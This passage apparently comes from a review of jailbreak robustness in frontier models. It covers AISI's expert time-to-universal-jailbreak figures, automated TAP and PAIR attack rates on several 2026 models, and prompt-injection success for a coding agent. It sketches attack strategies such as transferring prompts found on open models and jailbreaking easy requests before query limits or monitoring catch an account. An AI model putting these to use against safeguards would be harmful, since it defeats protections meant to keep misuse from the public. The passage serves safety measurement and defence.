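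An attacker could avoid these limits by running the search on an open model and sending only the finished prompt to the commercial one. The earlier results on transfer suggest that this is unreliable, but it requires few queries to the monitored service. The limits don't apply to downloaded models, and AISI points out that users can also switch off any additional monitors.

### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

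The clearest evidence that defences have made attacks harder comes from AISI, whose experts record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 report compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. Finding a universal jailbreak took ten minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for the later one.

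Part of this increase is due to the experts having different tasks. For the first system, they found and applied a public jailbreak, so the ten minutes don't include the time someone else had spent inventing it. For the second, they had to develop a new one. The increase therefore doesn't mean that inventing a jailbreak had become 40 times as hard. The change is still important for ordinary attackers, because copying a public jailbreak was no longer enough.

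Two systems are also too few to establish a general trend, and biological misuse is among the areas that companies defend most heavily. AISI found that progress elsewhere was uneven. Some very recent systems could be broken with simple, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. Within a single system, requests outside biology were often much easier to jailbreak. AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much effort each company put into its defences and where it directed that effort.

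By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so these jailbreaks did not cause the large loss of quality that some automated rewriting does. Anthropic's statement about Fable 5 may describe the first exception, but it covers only cybersecurity and only the period before launch.

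AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than the seven hours its experts took. Seven hours would deter someone acting on impulse, but it would hardly deter an organised group that needed only one universal jailbreak. AISI argues that delay still has value because it gives governments and companies time to prepare before dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available.

### Current models under automated attack

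Expert time is expensive to measure, so automated searches remain the main way to compare many models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's 2026 models on 7,826 harmful requests. The attackers were open models that did not refuse requests. Five judge models from different companies checked each apparent success, and at least four had to agree that the reply was harmful.

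| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR (part of the requests) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not tested |
| Fixed templates and encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

The last row shows how misleading a fixed test set could be, although the gap between TAP and the fixed methods is smaller than it looks, because Franco tried six fixed methods on each request and counted every attempt separately. Even if each success came from a different request, the fixed methods jailbroke only about 1.0% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. TAP succeeded on at least eight times as many requests on Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as many on Fable 5.

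These rates are far below the 60% to 94% that TAP achieved in 2024 against Claude 3 Opus and the GPT-4 models. Franco used a stricter standard for success and a smaller version of TAP, both of which would lower the newer figures. This version made three rewrites per prompt and kept at most four prompts at each of three levels, which allows at most 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 queries, compared with 340 in the original. But many of the 2024 searches succeeded within about 20 queries, so the lower query limit is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

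A larger budget would presumably have produced more jailbreaks, though perhaps not many more, since most successes came within the first one or two rounds of refinement. These early successes make query limits less useful, because an attacker may jailbreak the easiest requests before their account attracts attention. The search failed on more than 90% of requests for each model. Franco calls the models "reliably breakable", which is fair if an attacker would accept any harmful answer from a long list, but not if they need a particular one.

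TAP's lower success rate on Fable 5 may be due more to how often the model replied than to how it answered. Only 56% of TAP's attempts on Fable 5 got a reply, compared with 91% on Opus 4.8. Among the requests each model answered, TAP succeeded at nearly the same rate, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. A black-box test can't show whether the model or a classifier withheld the missing replies. If classifiers did, the improvement came mostly from that added layer, not from better safety training.

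Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, had the highest jailbreak rate. Franco concludes that robustness does not improve steadily from one version to the next. But Fable 5.1 was tested in a later round, with a newer attacker model and a different model scoring the replies during the search. It may be easier to jailbreak than Fable 5, or the attacks may have improved.

The absolute rates also depend on the judges. Four of the five judges each rated between 58% and 67% of all the replies they checked as harmful, while the fifth rated only 20% that way. Requiring all five to agree would have lowered every rate in the table considerably.

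Developers' own tests of repeated attacks often cover prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on the model as a coding agent, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If these are rates per attempt, and the attempts were independent, an attacker who used all 200 would succeed at least once about 56% of the time against Fable 5 and about 99% of the time against Opus 4.8. The true figures would be lower if the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios, but the improvement against a persistent attacker would still be much smaller than the fivefold improvement per attempt.
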